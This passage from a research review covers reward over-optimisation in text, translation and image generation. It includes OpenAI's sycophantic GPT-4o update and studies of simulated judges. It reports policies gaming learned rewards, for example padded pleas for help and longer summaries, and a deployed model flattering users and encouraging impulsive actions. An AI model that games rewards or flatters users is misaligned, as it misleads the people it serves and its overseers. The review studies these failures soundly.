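Length explains many of the empty translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were only just above the minimum length. On a subset of sentences, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for a beam of 10. Dividing the log probability by the length, a common remedy, gave 36.4. Length can't explain the fall in Zhang and colleagues' ratings, though, because all their continuations had 30 tokens.

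A second explanation is that highly probable text carries too little information. Holtzman and colleagues point out that people avoid stating the obvious, so natural writing regularly includes words readers would not have predicted. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) made this idea testable in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They define a text's information as its negative log probability and predict that people like texts whose information is close to the model's average, its entropy.

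For stories and news summaries, five people rated each of 200 texts per method. The information content of human-written and highly rated texts was within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than that of random samples, and texts inside that range had higher average ratings (p < 0.001). Poorly rated texts tended to contain much less information. The pattern remained after dividing information content by length.

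This evidence is correlational. A text that repeats one phrase contains little information, but readers may dislike it for the repetition itself. Zhang and colleagues' study also fits the claim imperfectly, because ratings peaked well above the average probability rather than near it. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were more probable than the turning point of −58.09.

Others attribute the repetition to training. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that a model's predicted next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token in the human text. The tendency to repeat is therefore present in single predictions, before any search over whole texts. Part of the difference may be because the most probable next word is often a common one, such as "the".

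Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, or most probable output, if its training data contain a few errors. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and the data occasionally contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the mode once errors make up more than about 8 in 10³⁰ examples. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, errors would have to make up more than a third of the data for this to happen.

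This account predicts that open-ended requests will have bad modes more often, and their results agree. They computed exact modes for 1,000 instructions using LLaMA-7B, a Meta model not trained to follow instructions. The mode was the empty string for 70.7% of the instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. In translation, the empty string became less probable as sentences got longer, but it was the mode more often because the probability of each good translation fell faster.

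If errors only hide good text, removing them should reveal it. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and found that it was nearly always fluent when the length allowed a full sentence. They also steered LLaMA-7B's beam search away from bad outputs on 248 instructions. Raters preferred the steered output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary one 30.5%, and the rest were ties. But the steering relied on a classifier trained with a reward model's scores, so it may have improved the answers in ways other than removing errors.

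These explanations can all be partly right, and *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) notes that having so many of them makes it hard to identify the primary cause of repetition.

### Translations that maximise a quality score

Translation researchers, like those working on summaries, have replaced probability with a score meant to measure quality. Metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, so they are learned rewards. Quality-estimation decoding is best-of-n with such a metric as the score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many translations, compares each with all the others and keeps the one with the best average score, which favours a translation similar to the others.

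Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that people preferred translations chosen in these ways to greedy ones. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found much less benefit with a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They used 400 passages in each of six language pairs, sampled 128 translations of each passage, and had raters mark the errors in the chosen ones. The same rater judged every version of a passage.

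Selecting translations with MetricX reduced MetricX's own error score from 1.58 to 0.66, averaged over 14 language pairs. But raters generally did not find translations chosen by a single metric better than those from greedy search, and in four cases they judged the chosen translations significantly worse. Selecting by average rank across several metrics did beat greedy search (p < 0.001).

In one example of a metric going wrong, a Chinese customer reports that a seller has not shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 11 error points and the greedy translation 1, but MetricX scored it higher than the greedy one. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates with one another but not with the source can reward a fluent mistake that many of them share.

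They also suggest that the earlier studies were more favourable because older systems wrote clumsily, so selection could make their translations more fluent. Raters scored Gemini's greedy translations above the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. These greedy translations were already fluent, so selection mainly made them less accurate. If this is right, the same metric can improve a weak system and harm a strong one. However, each translation had only one rater, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

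Checking the result with a second metric offers limited protection. Raters in this study found translations selected by MetricX-QE worse than greedy ones, but several other neural metrics scored them higher. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation, to examine the problem. When they used COMET to choose among 20 English-to-Chinese candidates, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. By an earlier calibration, a COMET gain of that size would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that percentage too high because comparisons with human scores of other translations showed the same distortion.

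### Evidence on newer models

Recent models differ from GPT-2 in ways that could move the mode. Training on full answers to instructions makes empty outputs rarer: among two tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, Yoshida and colleagues found empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of prompts. RLHF changes probabilities further. A policy that fully maximised the KL-penalised objective would give each answer y to a request a log probability of

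log new(y) = log old(y) + score(y)/λ + constant,

where "score" is the reward model's. Its most probable answer would therefore depend on the reward model as well as on human writing, and a turning point measured on GPT-2 needn't apply to it.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeats the older conclusion without measuring a new curve. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) states that model probability does not reliably match human preference, and supports this with studies from 2019 and 2021. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, warns that always choosing the most probable continuation often makes text repetitive, but notes that greedy search is still widely used, including in Google's Gemini report.

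High probability may be a good guide for tasks with one right answer. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved a constrained puzzle correctly with greedy search, and its answer had a log probability 19.8 higher than the alternative's. The paper cautions against generalizing from this single puzzle and suggests that in creative writing the most probable answer may still be dull.

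Translation researchers now take more precautions when they optimise a metric. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric to select translations and several others to evaluate them, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. The human ratings are the stronger safeguard, because some of the evaluation metrics are neural and may share the selecting metric's biases.

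## What happens to human preference when a learned reward is optimised harder?

Kovacs and colleagues tested selected translations at a single optimisation strength, the best of 128. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people about summaries of Reddit posts produced at several strengths (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020).

### Summaries that got better, then worse

The task was to summarise a post in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid labellers, who were given detailed instructions and regular feedback, chose the better of two summaries in about 65,000 comparisons. On a sample of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers used the labellers' choices to train summary-writing policies with RLHF.

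Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for the greater length of its summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a learned reward could be optimised by training policies against an earlier reward model with a range of KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation led labellers to prefer the policy's summaries more often. With further optimisation, the summaries got worse, and labellers' preference for them fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated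 with the labellers' preferences.

Three policies trained against this reward model show how λ, the weight of the penalty, controls the distance from the starting policy. The last column is the factor by which the average token in a 48-token summary has become more probable, using a geometric mean:

| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence | Average factor per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.08 |
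| 0.07 | 9.4 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 1.49 |

The researchers trained their final policies against later reward models, and these policies had divergences of 14 and 18. The over-optimised policy whose summaries they published had a divergence of 250. By the same calculation, its average token was about 180 times as probable as under the starting policy.

That policy's summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but in a bizarre style. One author wrote that their fridge had broken a month earlier and the landlord had not repaired it. The policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and continued with a complaint about harm "both financially and relationally", some swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a secretive girlfriend had much the same structure and many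 of the same misspellings.

Some of the over-optimised policy's style resembles weaknesses that Stiennon and colleagues found in their final reward models. They took human-written summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers had not asked for advice, and appended "What should I do?" The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 25% of the time. The over-optimised policy may have exploited the same error when it wrote pleas for help.

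The reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it longer, the larger model preferred the improved version 89% of the time, the same rate as human judges. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 66% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

### Optimising word overlap

Before learned rewards, researchers often scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE and their larger reward model agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy:

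| Policy that wrote the pair | Another labeller | Reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation only | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation only | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, after RLHF | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

People agreed with one another less often about the RLHF policy's summaries, so part of the drop in the last row is because those pairs were harder to judge. The reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as labellers agreed with one another, but ROUGE did no better than chance. Labellers' agreement with text probability, calculated with the smaller imitation model, also fell from 58.7% in the first row to 48.0% in the last.

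The researchers then optimised each score with best-of-n, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller imitation model and keeping the one scored highest by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. Selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selection by the reward models, and labellers liked its best results considerably less than those of any reward model.

We can calculate how far best-of-n moves a policy. Rank the policy's possible outputs by score and let p be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n outputs has density n·pⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities gives

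KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.2 for the best of 8 and 6.6 for the best of 2,048, though Wahi notes that it is strictly an upper bound. For example, a policy that always writes the same answer does not change, however large n is.

Best-of-n usually stays much closer to the starting policy than reinforcement learning does. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward-model scores were equal, but reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

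### Two fitted laws

Human choices are expensive, and mapping a whole preference curve takes many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, shifted so that the starting policy averaged 0.

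With d = √KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α governs the early gains and β governs how strongly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, so the results above 1,000 tested its predictions on data that hadn't been used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

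The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold score is β times d.

Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about n = 1,400:

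| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

This peak is very broad. Choosing the best of 100 samples gives 94% of the largest possible gain, and increasing n from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only 7% of that gain. The policy would not fall back to its starting score until n reached about 200 billion. With these values, a developer using best-of-n would run out of money for samples long before the score fell much.

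The position of the peak is much more sensitive to β than its height is. If β is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the best n is about 150 and the gold score at the peak is 1.00. If β is 0.15, the best n is about 180,000 and the peak score is 1.67. An error of 0.05 in β can therefore make the estimated best n wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is also sensitive to β because the ratio α/β is in an exponent. With α = 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4 if β is 0.5 and about 20 if β is 0.4. Values of α and β cannot be carried over from one law to the other, because each law is fitted separately. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at a divergence of almost 3,000.

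### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and after more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy and β shrank as the proxy grew, so size mainly delayed the decline. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising them achieved little.

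Policy size had less effect. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They had expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A KL penalty had the same effect as ending training sooner. It made the policy stop changing earlier but did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

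They also warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning's gold score rose more slowly at first and peaked higher.

A developer who watched only the proxy score would not have detected the peak, because that score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d, while the gold score fell. The laws also do not show where human preference would have peaked, because both the proxy and the judge were models.

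### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human choices, an approach called direct alignment. It relies on the formula for a policy that fully maximises the KL-penalised objective, in which the log probability of an answer rises by its score divided by λ. Turning the formula around gives

score(y) = λ · log( new(y) / old(y) ) + constant.

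The policy's probabilities therefore imply a score for every answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known version, uses these scores to train the policy with the same logistic loss used for reward models. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether direct alignment algorithms avoid over-optimisation. The experiments used Reddit summaries, policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of λ and three versions of the error. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged whether each policy's summaries were better than the human-written ones.

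In all three versions, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, policies often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. Completing at least one pass, as is usual, would have taken them well past the peak.

The smallest policy moved furthest from its starting point and started to decline almost immediately. The largest did much better, particularly with a version called IPO, where it showed little or no decline. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap and penalises anything wider. The fixed target probably helps keep the policy close to where it started.

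The law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d, which has the same form as the law for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. So the data are good evidence of a peak, but we can't tell from them which formula describes the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to training that doesn't fully determine the policy's behaviour. The data contain only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the error depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers a probability of 10%, and training reduces the chosen one to 2% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The error falls because the chosen answer is now 20 times as probable as the rejected one. But the total probability of all other answers, which nobody has judged, has risen from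 80% to 97.9%.

A falling probability for the chosen answers isn't a sign of failure in itself. In the experiments, the win rate at first rose as those probabilities fell, and it declined only beyond a certain point. The implied scores weren't a useful warning either, because among policies of the same size, their accuracy in predicting human choices had no visible relation to how often the policy's summaries won.

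Policies trained with DPO also tend to write longer and longer answers, so the researchers added a correction for length. The correction changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

### Image generators without human judges

Developers now train image generators in much the same way, using reward models fitted to people's choices between pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards and tracked several automatic scores. One reward, HPS, predicts human preference, and another uses an object detector to check whether the picture contains what the user asked for.

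Optimising for each reward raised its own score at the expense of others. Optimising for HPS produced oversaturated pictures that matched their descriptions less well, and HPS scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Optimising for the object detector's reward produced simple pictures with the object in the middle, and attractiveness scores fell. Every reward, including a combination of these two, also produced pictures with structural faults, such as extra limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

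To find out why, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as free of such faults and the other as faulty. They then checked which picture each reward model scored higher:

| Reward model | Sound picture | Tie | Faulty picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
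| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

HPS was not significantly better than guessing, and Aesthetic Score gave the faulty picture the higher score more often than chance would explain. Training a policy against either would have done little to discourage such faults. But the pairs were a small, hand-picked set, so they don't show how often the reward models rank ordinary pictures wrongly.

The automatic scores also give conflicting evidence about whether training did overall harm. In the training curves, attractiveness fell when the object detector was the reward. But every trained version did better than the original generator on a separate benchmark, which has its own scores for realism, attractiveness and agreement with the description, despite the structural faults. HPS training, for example, raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and attractiveness from 0.38 to 0.61. Only people's judgements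 at successive stages of training could show whether their liking rose, peaked or fell.

Other studies have similar gaps. *DiT-Reward* (2026) comes close to the necessary design because it compares pairs of generators at 18 stages between steps 60 and 1,080. The score from its new reward model rose from −0.94 to 5.06 during training with that model. But the judges were GPT-5 and Gemini rather than people, and averages over all 18 stages cannot show whether quality peaked during training. On those averages, the new reward model did slightly better than an existing one, HPSv3 (7.41 to 7.18 according to GPT-5).

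*Flash-BoN* (2026) describes another pattern as over-optimisation. When the researchers used ImageReward to select pictures, the average score of the selected pictures rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch, then stayed flat for the rest of a 300-second search. Since no people rated the pictures, the result does not show that people liked them less. The plateau could also mean that the reward model gives many good pictures nearly the same score, so a longer search cannot raise the average further.

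Optimising a reward can also change the general look of pictures. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), maximising UnifiedReward's scores made the pictures increasingly dark. The researchers then kept the same reward model but replaced each picture's score with the share of other pictures in its group that it beat. This left the pictures in the same order but greatly reduced the darkening, so the drift depended on how strongly the training responded to differences in score as well as on the order.

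### What people said about optimised outputs

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used human judgements to test several strengths of selection. For each description, the original image generator produced 32 pictures, and a version trained by reinforcement learning produced one. Human labellers marked which pictures were correct. The researchers then took the first n of the 32, had automatic judges select one, and checked whether the labellers had marked it correct.

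People found the selected picture correct for 69.8% of descriptions when n was 8 and about 74.3% when n was 32. The curve was still rising slowly at 32, with no sign of a peak. The picture from reinforcement learning was correct for 79.1%, and in 96% of bootstrap samples selection never matched reinforcement learning.

Here the automatic judges underrated the trained generator, passing its pictures for only 66.8% of descriptions. The gap between the judges and people was widest for descriptions that specified where objects should be, with 73.4% correct according to the judges and 92.4% according to people. The study is good evidence that selection up to n = 32 need not make pictures less accurate. But it measured correctness rather than preference, and people may dislike a correct picture.

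Three other studies asked people to choose between outputs, each at one strength of optimisation:

- In *Z-Reward* (2026), training raised the reward model's scores for realism, attractiveness, physical plausibility and agreement with the description. People who did not know which picture was which preferred the optimised generator on balance.
- In *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 people compared pictures for 100 descriptions from two generators trained in the same way with different reward models. They preferred the newer reward model's pictures 77.5% of the time.
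- In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which concerns text, the majority of raters preferred the optimised policy's answer in 50.7% of cases and the starting policy's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest.

The first and third results show that optimisation can leave people better off than at the start. The second does not show this, because people did not compare either generator with the original. It shows that the choice of reward model matters a great deal, since a 77.5% share corresponds to a difference of about 1.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale. All three results are compatible with a peak in human preference that training had not yet reached or had already passed. The raters in the text study were non-experts, and the researchers call it a small check, not a definitive evaluation.

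A reward model's score may even peak before human preference does. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), several widely used models, including PickScore and ImageReward, score high-quality pictures too low. If so, a developer who stopped at the proxy optimum would miss improvements that people would like.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A learned reward can also mislead a company that tests its product on real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

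OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

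Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations, which generally looked good. It also tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy directly.

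OpenAI therefore had to decide whether the favourable numbers outweighed a few people's unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

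The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, training on their approval makes answers more flattering, and the change looks like an improvement in a test that counts approval. A larger test of the same kind would only have measured that approval more precisely.

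Labellers disliked the Reddit summaries that the reward model scored highly, but here users' immediate liking apparently rose along with the reward. OpenAI objected to the longer-term effects of such answers. In a passage quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After a month of using the product, people may no longer prefer the answers they liked best on first reading.

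OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and called its explanation an early assessment. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, or whether the update would have been an improvement with less weight on that signal.

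## Can a simulated judge show where human preference peaks?

Most of the over-optimisation curves described so far come from gold reward models or language-model judges, mainly because human judgements are expensive.

Having people judge a policy at ten strengths would take about 7,800 comparisons, because detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 780 at each strength. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers for such comparisons, which cost about $0.30 and took up to a minute each. At that rate, one curve of preference against strength would cost about $2,300 and take up to 130 hours of rating. The study's simulated annotators, language models prompted to choose between answers, would have cost about $90.

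One human curve is therefore affordable, but a study that varies the size of the reward model and the amount of training data needs dozens of them. Even with 780 comparisons per strength, the curve is only rough. If people compare each version of the policy with the same reference answers, the difference between two versions' win rates has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

A simulated judge can be useful for ranking systems, or for showing that too much optimisation makes outputs worse, but still put the peak of human preference at the wrong amount of optimisation. If people like a policy best after 40 training steps and the judge scores it highest after 200, both curves rise and then fall, but a developer who relied on the judge would train for far too long.

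### The same optimisation with three sources of preferences

Dubois and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions. They collected preferences between pairs of its answers to 10,000 instructions and trained reward models on those preferences. They then optimised against the reward models using best-of-n, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs, and measured how often judges preferred each policy's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

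They did this with three sources of preferences, each of which provided both the training labels and the final judgements:

- crowdworkers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers;
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving three OpenAI models different prompts, with 25% of the training labels flipped at random;
- a single GPT-4 judge with one fixed prompt and no randomness.

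The simulated pool ranked systems well. Across 11 systems, its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human one. But the human win rates ranged from 6.5% to 69.8%, and such large differences are easy to rank. The win rates themselves were less similar:

| System | Win rate, simulated pool | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
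| ChatGPT, limited to short answers | 61.4% | 52.9% |

In the second and third rows, each column also used its own training labels.

With human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as the policies earned higher scores from the reward model. The simulated pool showed the same pattern. With the single GPT-4 judge, win rates did not decline. It also rated best-of-1,024 well above reinforcement learning, while people ranked the two in the opposite order. The judge's agreement rate did not reveal these differences, because it matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%).

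The study doesn't directly measure how far apart the human and simulated peaks were. Its curves plot win rate against the reward model's own score, and the human and simulated labels produced different reward models, so equal scores need not mean equal amounts of optimisation. For Dubois and colleagues, the best KL penalty weight was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, although part of this difference may come from the scales of the scores.

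A further test shows how misleading a simulated peak can be. People judged the best policies that reinforcement learning had produced from each source of labels:

| Training labels | Win rate, people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Simulated pool with flipped labels | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

Reinforcement learning raised the win rate by about 10 points according to the simulated pool, but people found the policy trained on the pool's labels no better than the starting model. Without human judgements at other training steps, we can't tell whether people's preference for this policy had peaked earlier and then fallen, or had never risen.

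### Why noisy labels mattered

Dubois and colleagues measured variability as the share of individual judgements that differed from the majority of three others. It was 35% for people, 43% for the simulated pool with flipped labels and 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can easily learn to imitate a consistent judge, which leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

Random flips make weak preferences harder to learn. If 60% of labels favour one kind of answer, flipping a quarter of all labels at random reduces that share to 55%. Detecting a 55–45 preference takes about four times as many comparisons as detecting a 60–40 one, so a reward model trained on the same number of labels makes more mistakes.

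When the researchers removed the random flips, win rates under best-of-n kept rising, even with all 13 simulated annotators. They tried several flip rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced a decline. The simulator therefore did not independently predict that human preference would fall. Higher flip rates also made over-optimisation stronger, so the position of the simulated peak probably depends on the rate they chose. Random flips are also a crude model of human disagreement, some of which comes from stable differences in taste.

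A decline can happen even without noisy labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold model always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better, and the gold score still fell under heavy optimisation. The reward models in that paper had at most 3 billion parameters, and the search used up to 60,000 samples. Dubois and colleagues used larger reward models and at most 1,024 samples, so their GPT-4 curve might also have fallen if they had optimised further.

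### Agreement on ordinary and optimised outputs

Developers usually validate a language-model judge by checking how often it agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. People also disagree with one another, so *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement rate with the rate between human raters.

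A judge can have a high agreement rate with people and still misplace the peak. Suppose people prefer a lightly optimised policy to a heavily optimised one in 60% of pairs, and two judges each agree with people on 80% of pairs. If the first judge's errors are random, it chooses the lightly optimised policy 56% of the time and gets the order right. If the second judge's errors all favour the heavily optimised policy, it chooses the lightly optimised one 40% of the time and reverses the order. Across a whole preference curve, errors that favour outputs more as optimisation increases move the peak, while random errors only flatten the curve.

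Judges may also be less reliable on optimised outputs than on the outputs used to validate the judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge on Reddit users' votes for stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories. Raychev and colleagues warn that this result does not establish that the judge would agree with people about stories written by optimised policies.

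One policy's rating from the gold judge rose to 803 points, then fell to 501 by training step 460. The study also trained smaller judges to imitate the gold judge and used them to train policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive, so the result may depend on the gold judge.

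Overall agreement can also hide how poorly a judge distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The lower figure is more relevant to an optimisation curve, which compares answers to the same prompts at different optimisation strengths. GPT-5 captured 61% of the possible gain from selection when it chose between two answers directly, but only 21% when it scored them separately. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release, so they may not be direct human ratings.

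Comparisons between judges and people on optimised outputs give mixed results. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten students compared outputs from two methods of improving a model's prompt. On 20 examples where a Llama judge had given the outputs different scores, an average of 87% of the students preferred the output with the higher score. This result is encouraging, but the study was very small, and a better prompt probably changes outputs less than long training does.

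In the translation study described earlier, several neural metrics favoured selected translations that human raters found worse than greedy ones. With image generators, automatic judges instead underrated pictures from models trained with reinforcement learning. A simulated judge may therefore place the peak later or earlier than humans would.

### Control and shared errors

Simulation gives researchers control they cannot have with people. Dubois and colleagues could separate the effect of random label noise from that of having many annotators, whereas researchers cannot make a group of crowdworkers exactly 25% noisier. A frozen gold model also gives the same output the same score every time, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. Because researchers can measure the gold score at every optimization strength, they know where it peaks and can check whether a method for finding peaks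 works.

A judge can give repeatable scores without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's judgments.

The main objection to simulation is that the judge may share the proxy's errors. In the earlier example with settings on a line, people like 6 best and the proxy scores 9 highest. Suppose the judge's score is the average of people's liking and the proxy's score:

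−½[(x − 6)² + (x − 9)²] = −(x − 7.5)² − 2.25.

The judge's peak is at 7.5, so the displacement appears to be 1.5 instead of 3, and the preference loss 2.25 instead of 9. A judge that shares half of the proxy's error therefore hides three-quarters of the loss. If the judge and the proxy were identical, the experiment would show no displacement.

People and simulated judges may both err by favouring long answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64% of the time. They preferred answers with lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. These preferences match well on ordinary answers, but optimisation changes the answers. The average length rose from 278 characters for the starting model to 570 with best-of-16. The 62% figure doesn't show at what length people would start to prefer shorter answers, or whether the judges would agree.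 *PromptOps* reports that even stronger judges can remain biased towards long answers, answers in a particular position and outputs from their own model family.

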